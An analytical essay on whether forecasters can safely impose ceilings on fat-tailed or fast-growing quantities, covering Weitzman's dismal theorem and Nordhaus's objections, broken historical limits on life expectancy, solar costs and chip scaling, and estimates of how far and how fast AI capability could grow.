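Weitzman (2009) made the best-known argument that a forecaster can't safely cut off a tail, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He started with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Averaging 22 published studies, he put the chance that it exceeds 7°C at about 5% and the chance that it exceeds 10°C at about 1%.

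These tails are long partly because warming feeds on itself. If a doubling would cause 1.2°C of warming without feedbacks, and g measures the strength of the feedbacks, then

climate sensitivity = 1.2/(1 − g)

Sensitivity exceeds x when g is within 1.2/x of 1. Doubling x halves that range, so if g has some probability density all the way up to 1, sensitivity has a fat tail with an exponent of 1. When g is close to 1, small additions to it also raise sensitivity a lot. Weitzman added 0.067 to g for carbon dioxide and methane released by warming soils and other natural stores, which raised a sensitivity of 7°C to 11.5°C and one of 10°C to 22.6°C. He rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called them "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

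The theorem itself doesn't use these figures. It concerns what happens when people have to learn the spread of a distribution from limited data:

1. Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, as a multiple of today's. Let Y = ln C.
2. Assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, it is worth four times as much when consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much when consumption falls to 1%.
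3. The value today of one guaranteed extra unit in the future is then proportional to the average of C^(−η), which equals the average of e^(−ηY). This is expected marginal utility.
4. If Y follows a normal distribution with known mean μ and standard deviation s, that average is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.
5. In practice nobody knows s. Weitzman supposes that people estimate it from n observations and start with a prior belief proportional to s^(−k). Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose density falls only as |y|^(−(n + k)).
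6. As Y falls towards minus infinity, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially while the density shrinks only as a power. Expected marginal utility is therefore infinite, however large n is.

The result holds even if Y has a firm lower limit for each value of s, because s has no limit. The limit on losses then behaves like the uncertain ceiling in the earlier example, which left a fat tail.

The infinity comes from outcomes in which consumption is too low for anyone to survive. If η = 2 and n + k = 10, for example, the contribution to the average far out in the tail is proportional to e^(2|y|) × |y|^(−10). This shrinks until |y| reaches 5, where consumption is 0.7% of today's, and then grows without limit. At |y| = 20 it is ten million times as large as at 5, but consumption is two billionths of today's.

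### Why Weitzman rejected truncation

Weitzman knew that consumption can't fall that far, and put a floor under it himself. The floor depends on λ, the rate at which people trade consumption for safety. With λ = 100, a person would give up 1% of consumption to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which is roughly what studies of the value of a human life suggest. For civilisation as a whole he thought λ should be much higher, but had no way to measure it. The minimum level of consumption, D, is

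D = (1 + (η − 1)λ)^(−1/(η − 1))

At η = 2 this is 1/(1 + λ). If q is the chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove that risk is qλ/(1 + qλ).

| λ | Minimum consumption, compared with today | Share worth giving up to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Weitzman gives the 83% figure as an example. Every row is finite, but the answer depends on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. He likewise objects that truncating the probabilities or limiting the utility function replaces infinity with a large number whose size depends on an arbitrary choice. The only solution he accepts is strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage.

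If λ were fixed, more data would steady the estimate of the spread and make the disasters near D too improbable to matter. But for any given amount of data, a high enough λ makes them matter again. The shares in the table also depend on the size of the risk, and for a risk of one in a million they fall to 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%.

### Objections to the tail

The economist William Nordhaus, who built one of the first models of the costs and benefits of climate policy, replied within months. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he argued that the theorem needs conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. He gave more numbers in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

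Nordhaus also objected that if the 22 studies contain independent evidence, averaging their 95th percentiles exaggerates the uncertainty. For example, averaging the margin of error from ten observations with the margin from 10,000 gives a result more than 15 times as wide as pooling the data would. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that the studies mostly used different models and methods, so it would be wrong to pool them as if they were samples from one model. He added that he would still find the chance of exceeding 6.4°C disturbing if it were 2% instead of 5%.

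Nordhaus also questioned whether consumption has a fat enough tail to make expected marginal utility infinite. If consumption C itself follows a power law near zero, so that 1/C has a tail exponent of α, expected marginal utility is finite as long as η is below α. Weitzman instead assumes a power law for ln C, which gives 1/C a tail fatter than any power law, so expected marginal utility is infinite for any positive η.

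Nordhaus estimated the exponent from changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than 50% in 1.1% of cases. The exponent was about 4.2 for falls of at least 15%, and 2.36, give or take 0.75, for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

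This evidence is weaker than it looks. By the condition above, an exponent of 3 requires a risk aversion of only 3. Nordhaus seems to have put the exponent of the survival function into a formula meant for the exponent of the density, which is one larger. For the largest falls, the exponent's margin of error includes 2, the value Weitzman uses for η. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and a country in collapse can receive food and aid from elsewhere, which would not be possible if the whole world collapsed.

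Another way to thin the tail is to find a physical ceiling on warming. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica. Carbon dioxide warms the climate, but a warmer climate also releases carbon dioxide, so simply comparing the two records overstates the gas's warming effect. He treated the overstated figure, 10.8°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, as an upper bound and suggested truncating the distribution at about 12°C. This is a process limit, because it assumes that the relationship from past ice ages would hold in a much hotter world.

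Nordhaus drew on *Bounded Uncertainty and Climate Change Economics* (2010), in which Costello and colleagues showed that an upper limit on warming removes the infinity, and that the amount worth paying to avoid climate change hardly depends on the limit over a wide range. A rough calculation suggests why. Nordhaus's climate model divides consumption by 1 + 0.002388 × T² at a warming of T degrees. Weitzman preferred to multiply consumption by an exponential. With the same coefficient, this is e^(−0.002388T²), which gives nearly the same losses at low temperatures. With the exponential and η = 2, an extra dollar is worth twice as much at 12°C as without warming, and about seven times as much at 20°C. If the chance of exceeding 20°C is only 1%, the average value of an extra dollar hardly depends on whether the ceiling is 12°C or 20°C. At 40°C, however, the dollar is worth about 2,000 times as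 much as without warming.

But a ceiling on temperature does not put a useful ceiling on damage. Suppose the exponent grows with the fourth power of temperature instead of the square, and the curve still gives a 1.5% loss at 2.5°C. Then 12°C leaves 0.04% of consumption, and an extra dollar is worth more than seven million times as much. Nobody has observed 12°C of warming, so there are no data to choose between the curves. In his original paper, Weitzman allowed that a law of physics might limit warming but argued that the loss of welfare would remain practically unbounded. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) also acknowledged that even a fat tail of temperatures has little effect if damages are as mild as on Nordhaus's original curve, which takes away only 19% of output at 10°C.

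### Objections to the utility function

Other critics accept the fat tail but reject the value that Weitzman's formula gives to ruin. With η above 1, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so a society should pay almost anything to avoid the slightest chance of it. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the formula, we should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, which is how people treat their own death when they accept small risks of it.

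If marginal utility has a maximum, its average can't exceed that maximum, whatever the distribution. A fat-tailed forecast may then be less worrying than a thin-tailed one. Weitzman compared a fat-tailed Pareto distribution of warming with a thin-tailed normal distribution, both fitted to the same central estimates. With greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million, the chance of at least 5°C of warming is 25% under the Pareto and 29% under the normal. The chance of at least 10°C is 3.2% under the Pareto and 0.1% under the normal. Someone who thinks that harm reaches its maximum at 5°C should therefore worry slightly more about the normal forecast.

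It is also unclear what the formula measures when consumption is near zero. Economists estimate η from choices about ordinary gains and losses, and nobody has tested those estimates on people living on 1% of today's income. Below subsistence, people die, and the loss then depends on how many lives end and how many future people never exist, which a formula for the value of an extra dollar doesn't measure. This seems to me the weakest part of the theorem, and Weitzman uses a single unknown number, λ, to account for these losses.

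### What remains of the theorem

Weitzman replied that the objection to the utility function also applies to Nordhaus, who uses the same kind of function in his own models. If that function gives absurd results in the extremes, then Nordhaus's moderate results also depend on how he treats the extremes. Weitzman also argued that a policymaker who gives equal credence to the fat-tailed and thin-tailed models should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because mistakes in that direction do less harm.

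They also disagreed about whether people could wait for more evidence and then change course. Weitzman was sceptical because about 35% of the carbon dioxide we add to the air is still there after a century, and about 20% after a thousand years. He thought fat tails justified stronger action than the usual models recommend, but said it was unclear how much stronger. He did not claim that the world should spend everything it has on climate policy.

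These objections rule out the infinity, since it comes from levels of consumption at which the formula has no clear meaning. They weaken Weitzman's claim about sensitivity much less. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a full model of the climate and economy, and found that welfare estimates depended strongly on the tail, though the discount for time could still matter. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies, so the forecaster has to check each case.

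### Moving the ceiling tenfold

Nordhaus describes one such check for building codes. Suppose planners ignore earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They repeat the analysis with the cutoff at one in 1,000 years, one in 10,000 and so on. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the tail doesn't affect the rule. If it rises but levels off, the tail matters, but the planners can still find a best distance. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres and beyond, there is no best distance.

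The same check works for a ceiling:

1. Write down the decision and what would change it, such as the highest price worth paying for insurance.
2. Calculate the result with the ceiling at H.
3. Move the ceiling to 10H, keep everything else the same, and calculate again.
4. See whether the decision changes.

The last step is to compare decisions, because a forecast can change a great deal without affecting the choice. Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem contains no policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they add the same amount to the expected loss under every policy and so give no reason to choose one over another.

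Suppose losses follow the Pareto example, and a town can build a wall that prevents every loss up to 1,000 but is useless against anything larger. The wall saves 30.9 on average if the ceiling is 10,000 and 30.7 if it is 100,000, so a town that can build it for 20 should do so in either case. Full insurance is worth 100 with the lower ceiling and 316 with the higher one, if the town cares only about averages. At a price of 200, the town should therefore buy it only if the higher ceiling is correct.

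If a decision fails the test, the next step is to estimate how likely the higher ceiling is. If the town gives it a 1% chance, the expected loss rises only from 100 to about 102, and insurance at 200 is still a bad deal. The insurance becomes worthwhile when the chance reaches about 46%. A decision that passes at ten times the ceiling can still fail at a million times, so someone who doesn't know the ceiling's order of magnitude should test even higher ceilings.

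Ten is only a convenient factor, and it should multiply a quantity that can sensibly change that much. For earthquakes, that quantity can be energy, since a tenfold increase adds only about 0.7 to the magnitude. Raising a limit on warming from 12°C to 120°C would be absurd, so for climate the forecaster should move the limit on losses instead. Weitzman's example then clearly fails, because a tenfold change in λ moves the share worth paying from 33% to 83%.

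Sometimes the decision-maker can set a ceiling by contract. An insurer who limits each payout to 10,000 has an expected payout of at most 199 in the Pareto example, even if losses have no ceiling. The policyholder bears the rest of any loss above the limit and still has to worry about how large it could be.

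## How past ceilings on growth and progress have fared

A forecaster can estimate the chance that a ceiling is wrong by looking at how earlier ceilings fared. Experts have declared limits to many long-running trends, including life expectancy, the falling cost of solar power and the miniaturisation of computer chips. Many of those limits proved wrong within a few years, but some trends did stop, and nobody has a full count of either group.

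### Life expectancy

In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach, and concluded that life expectancy would never exceed 64.75 years. Life expectancy in the United States was then about 57. Dublin had no figures for New Zealand, where the life expectancy of non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 years in 1921.

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, compared published ceilings on life expectancy with the highest female life expectancy in any country. That record rose almost linearly, by about three months a year, from a little over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan. By then it had passed every ceiling published between 1928 and 1990, on average five years after publication, but had not passed some later ones.

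Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel argued in *In Search of Methuselah* (1990) that life expectancy at birth was highly unlikely to exceed 85, because death rates at all ages would have to fall by 55%. That figure fits a rule of thumb: an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving death rates at every age adds about eight years of life. The rule sets no maximum, but each further eight years requires another halving. For life expectancy to keep rising by three months a year, death rates would have to fall by about 2% a year indefinitely.

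Olshansky and colleagues also said that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years without a breakthrough against ageing itself. Japanese women passed that mark in 1996. Their life expectancy at birth passed 85 years in 2002, but the average for Japanese men and women together is still slightly lower. Oeppen and Vaupel tracked the longer-lived sex in the leading country, so a ceiling meant for whole populations is broken sooner in their comparison than it would be in most countries.

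The trend has weakened since 2002. Oeppen and Vaupel expected the record to reach 100 in about six decades, which would put it at about 90 by now. Japanese women averaged 87.1 in 2024. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reply from France's national institute for demographic studies, argues that the pace had always varied. Progress against heart disease raised life expectancy more slowly than earlier progress against infectious diseases did.

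Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, found that gains in life expectancy had slowed in the longest-lived populations between 1990 and 2019. They expect at most 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100, unless medicine can slow ageing considerably. Dublin had made a similar exception in 1928 for "radical innovations". A ceiling with such an exception describes what existing methods can achieve. It becomes a forecast only if we assume nobody will find new ones, which is premise 3 of the no-mechanism argument.

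A slowdown does not show where the ceiling is, or even that it is near. Oeppen told the Los Angeles Times (*We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*) that a limit must exist, but he thought people were nowhere near it.

### The cost of solar power

Models of the world's energy system often include a floor cost, a limit below which a technology's cost can never fall. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 22 floor costs for installed solar systems from papers published between 1997 and 2020. The table gives some of them in 2020 dollars per kilowatt, alongside the average cost owners paid.

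| Model and year of publication | Floor | Average cost that year | When the average fell below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESSAGE, 1997 | 1,784 | 17,038 | 2016 |
| POLES, 2000 | 2,498 | 13,465 | 2013 or 2014 |
| TIMES-G5, 2009 | 3,123 | 5,112 | 2012 |
| IMACLIM, 2012 | 1,274 | 3,021 | 2018 |
| POLES (higher of two), 2014 | 2,626 | 2,393 | Before publication |
| GCAM, 2017 | 1,995 | 1,432 | Before publication |
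| REMIND, 2020 | 491 | 883 | Not by 2024 |

By 2020 the average cost had fallen below ten of the 22 floors. The International Renewable Energy Agency, IRENA (2025), put the 2024 average at $691, which is below 15 of them. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly $580 in 2020 prices, which is below 17. Modellers published the other five floors, which range from $245 to $525, in 2016 or later, when they could already see how far costs had dropped.

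Way and colleagues found no evidence for the floors that they considered hard. Modellers seem to have relied mostly on their own judgement, and lowered the floors in later versions of their models with little explanation. They also had a practical reason to include floors. A model that lets costs fall as production grows tends to put all investment into the fastest-improving technology, and a floor prevents this. But in many models, costs fall more slowly as they approach the floor, so it can distort the results long before costs reach it.

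The effect on projections was large. Nine modelling teams produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Way and colleagues report that the average projected fall was 2.6% a year and that no projection reached 6%. The actual rate was 15%. Over ten years, the cost would fall by 23% at the average projected rate, compared with 80% at the actual rate.

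The decline in solar costs may now be slowing. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that these costs have begun to stabilise and that IRENA expects smaller reductions up to 2035 than in the past. Electricity from new solar plants cost $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, the same as in 2024. One flat year is weak evidence that costs have reached a floor, because they have already fallen below many predicted floors.

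### Solar deployment

*Beyond 2050* (2025) notes that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, repeatedly underestimated how much solar capacity people would install. Its annual outlooks kept showing new installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. Many scenarios in the outlooks assumed that governments would keep their existing policies, so they were not strictly forecasts. Many readers still used them as forecasts, and nearly all the errors were underestimates.

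According to IRENA, the world added 690 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, of which more than 500 gigawatts was solar. The IEA's scenarios no longer look obviously low. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues built a statistical model from the growth of wind and solar power in individual countries (*Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, 2026). The IEA's 2024 stated-policies scenario has more solar power than the model's 75th percentile.

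Extrapolating the trend instead would not have been reliable. Jakhmola and colleagues fitted simple curves to data up to 2015 and used them to project solar's share of the world's electricity in 2023, which was actually 5.3%. An exponential curve, which has no ceiling, gave 12%, while a logistic curve, which levels off, gave 1.5%. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extended the solar trend to 20% of all the world's energy by 2027, which is now out of reach. The same paper notes that extrapolating nuclear power's growth in 1980 would have produced a far too optimistic forecast.

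The logistic curve fails because early data contain almost no information about its ceiling. The curve is

y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and t₀ the time at which growth is fastest. Long before t₀, this is nearly the same as L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Doubling L and moving t₀ later by ln(2)/k leaves that expression unchanged. With k at 0.35, two forecasters could disagree about the ceiling by a factor of two and about the turning point by only two years, and the early data would fit both equally well. A distant ceiling on growth is therefore as hard to detect as a distant ceiling on a fat tail.

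### Computer chips

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask, a process called optical lithography. The narrowest line they can print is roughly

line width = k₁ × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ reflects the quality of the rest of the process. A good machine in the late 1970s used light of 436 nanometres with an NA of 0.28 and a k₁ of about 0.8, so it could print lines of about 1,250 nanometres. Many engineers expected the method to fail at around 1,000 nanometres and give way to X-rays or electron beams.

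The formula was right, but none of its three inputs was fixed. Engineers moved to shorter wavelengths and built larger lenses. They also put water between the lens and the chip, which raised the NA above 1, the maximum in air. At a wavelength of 193 nanometres, with an NA of 1.35 and the theoretical minimum k₁ of 0.25, the limit is 36 nanometres. Chipmakers got below that by exposing each layer several times, and from about 2019 they mass-produced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

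Predictions that Moore's law would end have a similar history. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the early 2000s, the insulating layer of silicon dioxide inside each transistor was only about five atoms thick, and current leaked through it. That was a real physical limit for silicon dioxide, but in 2007 Intel switched to a hafnium compound, which works equally well in a thicker layer. Transistor counts doubled about every two years on average between Intel's first processor in 1971, which had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor in 2024, which joins two chips and has 208 billion.

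Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stalled. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, an increase of about 40% a year. By 2024 they had reached 6.2 gigahertz, when the earlier rate would have taken them past 3,000 gigahertz.

The reason was heat. The heat from each square millimetre of a chip is proportional to

N × C × V² × f

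where N is the number of transistors in that area, C the electrical capacitance of each, V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor s. N then rises by s², C falls by s and f can rise by s, so the heat grows as s² × V². For decades they also lowered the voltage by s, which kept the heat constant. In the early 2000s the voltage got stuck near one volt, because a transistor that works at a very low voltage never switches off completely. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to reduce the leaking current tenfold, however well it is made. With the voltage fixed, each shrink that doubled the number of transistors also doubled the heat.

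Engineers could calculate in advance that heat would limit processor speeds. Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned in 2001 that if the trend continued, processors would soon produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor. Yet Intel had designed its Pentium 4 expecting later versions to reach 10 gigahertz, so experts can also be too slow to accept a ceiling.

Even this ceiling depends on how much people will pay for cooling. Hobbyists have run processors at more than 9 gigahertz by cooling them with very cold liquids. Computers also kept getting faster after the stall, because manufacturers put several processors on each chip and programmers learned to divide work between them.

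### The fastest growth on record as a limit

Some energy researchers use the fastest growth yet seen as a guide to what is feasible. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, studied the 60 largest electricity markets:

1. They fitted S-shaped curves to the growth of wind and solar power in each country.
2. Where growth had stopped accelerating, they measured its maximum rate, as a share of the country's total electricity supply per year.
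3. They compared these rates with the growth that climate scenarios require for the whole world or for large regions.

*Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, an article for the Breakthrough Institute, reports that the typical maximum growth rate in a country was 0.8% of electricity supply a year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar. Ireland reached 2.6% for wind and Chile 1.8% for solar, but large countries rarely exceeded the 1.5% that Britain reached for wind or the 1.1% that Japan reached for solar. At least half of the scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C or 2°C require faster growth than any large country had achieved. About a quarter require solar to grow by more than 3.3% of supply a year worldwide.

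The obvious objection is that this method excludes anything new by construction. Every record was once unprecedented, so in an earlier year the same test would have ruled out the growth that now serves as the benchmark. If the maximum rates of n countries and of the next m countries all come from the same distribution, the chance that the later group contains a new record is

m/(n + m)

After 60 countries, the next 20 have a 25% chance of setting one. A limit placed at the old record makes that chance zero. (Estimates of how fast glaciers can move have the same weakness.)

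How far a new record exceeds the old one depends on how fat the tail is. In the Pareto example with α = 0.5, half of all new records are at least four times the previous one. Growth measured as a share of electricity supply probably has a much thinner tail, since the share can't exceed 100%. But solar's share of China's electricity rose by about two percentage points in 2024, nearly twice Japan's rate, which had been the record for a large country three years earlier.

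Cherp and colleagues wrote that matching or exceeding the national records worldwide "may be challenging", not that faster growth was impossible. They supported this with evidence that countries which adopted wind and solar later had not reached higher maximum rates, contrary to the hope that latecomers would automatically do better. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change*, however, Cherp also spoke of possible "natural limits" to the speed of expansion. The national records alone can't establish a natural limit, because subsidies, planning rules and local opposition affect how fast a country builds.

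Three of the same researchers worked with Jakhmola on the 2026 study, which revises their earlier findings. Many countries that seemed to have passed their peak later sped up again, often after a change of policy, and in some, including Australia and China, growth after the first peak was faster. The newer model gives probabilities instead of a yes or no. A pledge by more than 130 countries to triple renewable capacity by 2030 is near its 95th percentile, so success is unlikely but possible under the model. Jakhmola and colleagues acknowledge that a model based on past trends can't predict sudden shifts, such as those after a geopolitical crisis.

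### The ceilings that nobody remembers

Like the famous scientific exclusions, these cases are not a fair sample, because people mostly remember the failures. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (2020), for example, redrew Oeppen and Vaupel's chart of broken ceilings for a wide audience. If only 20% of published ceilings failed, but people were ten times as likely to remember a ceiling that failed as one that held, 71% of the ceilings they remembered would be failures.

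Even a complete list would be hard to interpret, because a ceiling that has held so far might still fail. Oeppen and Vaupel's average of five years covers only ceilings that had fallen by 2002, and any that last longer will raise it. The failures also aren't independent, so they are closer to two pieces of evidence than to several dozen. One steady rise in life expectancy broke a whole series of ceilings, and one steady fall in solar costs broke 17 floors, several of them from successive versions of the same model.

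Solar power is an unusual case. Way and colleagues report that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Fossil fuels cost about the same as they did 140 years ago, carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. A cautious floor under the cost of any of these would have held and gone unnoticed. A modeller in 1997 who knew only that most technologies don't get much cheaper had some reason to expect solar costs to level off. But solar had already been getting cheaper for decades, and Way and colleagues find that technologies that start to improve steadily tend to keep improving.

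The failure rate of ceilings in general is therefore unknown. The grounds for a particular ceiling are a better guide to its chances.

### Grounds that held and grounds that failed

Clock speeds stalled because energy is conserved. Each time a transistor switches, it turns a known amount of electrical energy into heat, which has to leave through the surface of the chip. Rearranging the circuit can't make that energy disappear. A fixed supply of a resource can have a similar effect. Way and colleagues reject floor costs for solar power but think a floor might be defensible for energy from crops, because the crops compete with food for limited farmland.

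A limit based on one technology often holds for that technology but not for the overall trend. Silicon dioxide failed as an insulator in chips at a few atoms' thickness, but another material replaced it. A replacement also needs someone to pay for it. Chipmakers had a huge market for each improvement, while builders of very fast aircraft did not. The official speed record for jet aircraft has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976, although a rocket plane had flown twice as fast in 1967. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay prompted by predictions that AI progress would level off, attributes the plateau partly to the limits of the engines and partly to a lack of will to develop better ones.

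The weakest ceilings seem to rest on little more than surprise that a trend has gone so far. Oeppen and Vaupel thought this was true of the ceilings set by demographers, who "were unable to imagine" life expectancy rising much further. The same essay also gives the example of the United Nations' birth-rate projections, which repeatedly showed declines levelling off in countries where birth rates kept falling.

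For a trend that nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the assumption that a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form, the chance that a trend of age T continues for at least another t years is

T/(T + t)

This is a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1. Record life expectancy had been rising steadily for 160 years when Oeppen and Vaupel wrote, so the rule gave a 3% chance that the trend would end within five years and an 11% chance that it would end within 20. Experts who announced an imminent limit needed strong evidence to outweigh those odds, and most had little.

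When there is evidence of a physical limit, it should replace Lindy's law. In 2004 processors had been getting faster for 33 years, and Lindy's law would have given a 94% chance that the trend would last at least two more. An engineer who had calculated how much heat faster processors would produce had good reason to expect it to end sooner.

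## Limits on how far and limits on how fast

A quantity can be limited in how far it grows and in how fast it grows. For sea-level rise by 2100, the useful ceiling came from the limit on speed. The same distinction applies to forecasts of AI capability. Researchers can roughly estimate how far AI is from some physical limits, but nobody knows of a physical limit on its rate of progress that is low enough to help with a forecast a few years ahead.

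### From an uncertain growth rate to a fat tail

Growth compounds, so moderate uncertainty about the rate becomes enormous uncertainty about the level. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a constant but unknown rate g, so that it reaches e^(gT) after T years. Suppose also that the forecaster's belief about g follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 a year:

P(g > y) = e^(−y)

The level exceeds x whenever g exceeds ln(x)/T, so

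P(level > x) = e^(−ln(x)/T) = x^(−1/T)

This is a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and α = 1/T. A thin-tailed belief about the rate therefore produces a fat-tailed forecast of the level, and the tail gets fatter as the horizon lengthens. The mean is finite for horizons shorter than a year and infinite for longer ones. At two years α is 0.5, which gives the distribution used in all the worked examples.

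A ceiling on the growth rate also sets a ceiling on the level at any given date. If the growth rate g can't exceed 4.6 a year, which means hundredfold growth every year, a level that starts at 1 can't exceed 10,000 after two years, and its mean is 100. Doubling the rate ceiling to 9.2 squares the ceiling on the level, to 100 million, and raises the mean to 10,000.

| Years ahead | α | Median with no ceiling | Mean if g is at most 4.6 | Mean if g is at most 9.2 |
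|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 8 | 5,050 | 50 million |
| 5 | 0.2 | 32 | 25 million | 2.5 × 10^15 |

Small errors matter too. If the rate ceiling should have been 10% higher, the two-year mean rises from 100 to 158.

The exponential distribution is a convenient choice, but other distributions cause similar problems. If g follows a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1, the mean level is always finite, but it grows from 55 after two years to 40 million after five. If the belief about g has a fat tail, the mean is infinite at every horizon. The infinity in Weitzman's dismal theorem arises in the same way, from a power law for the logarithm of consumption.

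### How far AI is from physical limits

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much further AI can improve, measured in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently the software uses it. It estimates that software has room to improve by about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), chip technology by about 6, and chip production by 5 using energy captured on Earth or 14 using all the Sun's energy.

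The software estimate starts with human learning, which takes about 10^24 calculations over a lifetime. Forethought projected that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29. If each calculation is equally useful in both cases, the software is 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than a brain. A brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is a blind search. Forethought therefore adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, a range taken from work by Davidson and Houlden. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

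The chip estimate uses Landauer's limit, a law of physics about the heat that computing must produce. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

energy = k × temperature × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperature is in kelvin. At room temperature, one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought assumes that a calculation with 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Chips at the time managed about 10^13, so they could improve by a factor of roughly 3 million. Only a factor of about 200 of this seems possible with the current type of chip.

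The limit on chip production is energy. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI chips 300,000 times, or 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's entire output would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

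Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The estimates ignore regulation and other human constraints, and progress could slow long before it reaches any physical limit. The limits could also be higher than estimated. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information, so reversible computing, which avoids erasing it, could in principle use less energy than that limit implies.

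The software figure is the least certain of the three because most of it comes from judgement about how much a learner could improve on the brain. It also depends on the projected number of calculations used to train GPT-6. If training took 10^27 calculations, the gap to human learning would be 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5.

### Why a distant limit barely constrains the next few years

To gain 12 orders of magnitude in two years, software would have to improve a millionfold each year. In the worked example, the chance of this is only one in a million, so the ceiling removes almost no probability. The ceiling makes the mean finite, but it is still a million. With Forethought's range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, the mean could be anywhere from about 32,000 to 32 million.

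Current rates are far lower. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three to six each year. At those rates, software efficiency would take 15 to 25 years to improve by 12 orders of magnitude. The limit could therefore matter for a forecast of 2050, but it hardly affects one for 2028. Narrowing a forecast for the next few years requires a limit on the rate of improvement.

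### Growth that would reach infinity

So far g has been constant. But AI systems already help with AI research, so progress might speed up as they improve. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the equation that researchers often use for this:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of capability, k sets the speed, and r determines the kind of growth. Growth is exponential if r is 1 and slower than exponential if r is less than 1. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at the time

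t* = A₀^(1−r)/(k(r − 1))

where A₀ is the starting level. With A₀ and k equal to 1 and r equal to 2, the level is 2 after six months, 12 after eleven months and infinite after a year.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The equation must fail before t*, but it could describe a long stretch of growth first. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) cites as a warning a well-known 1960 model that implied the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now about 8 billion, and growth slowed because people had fewer children, long before the planet ran out of room.

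If dA/dt is some other function f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ upwards

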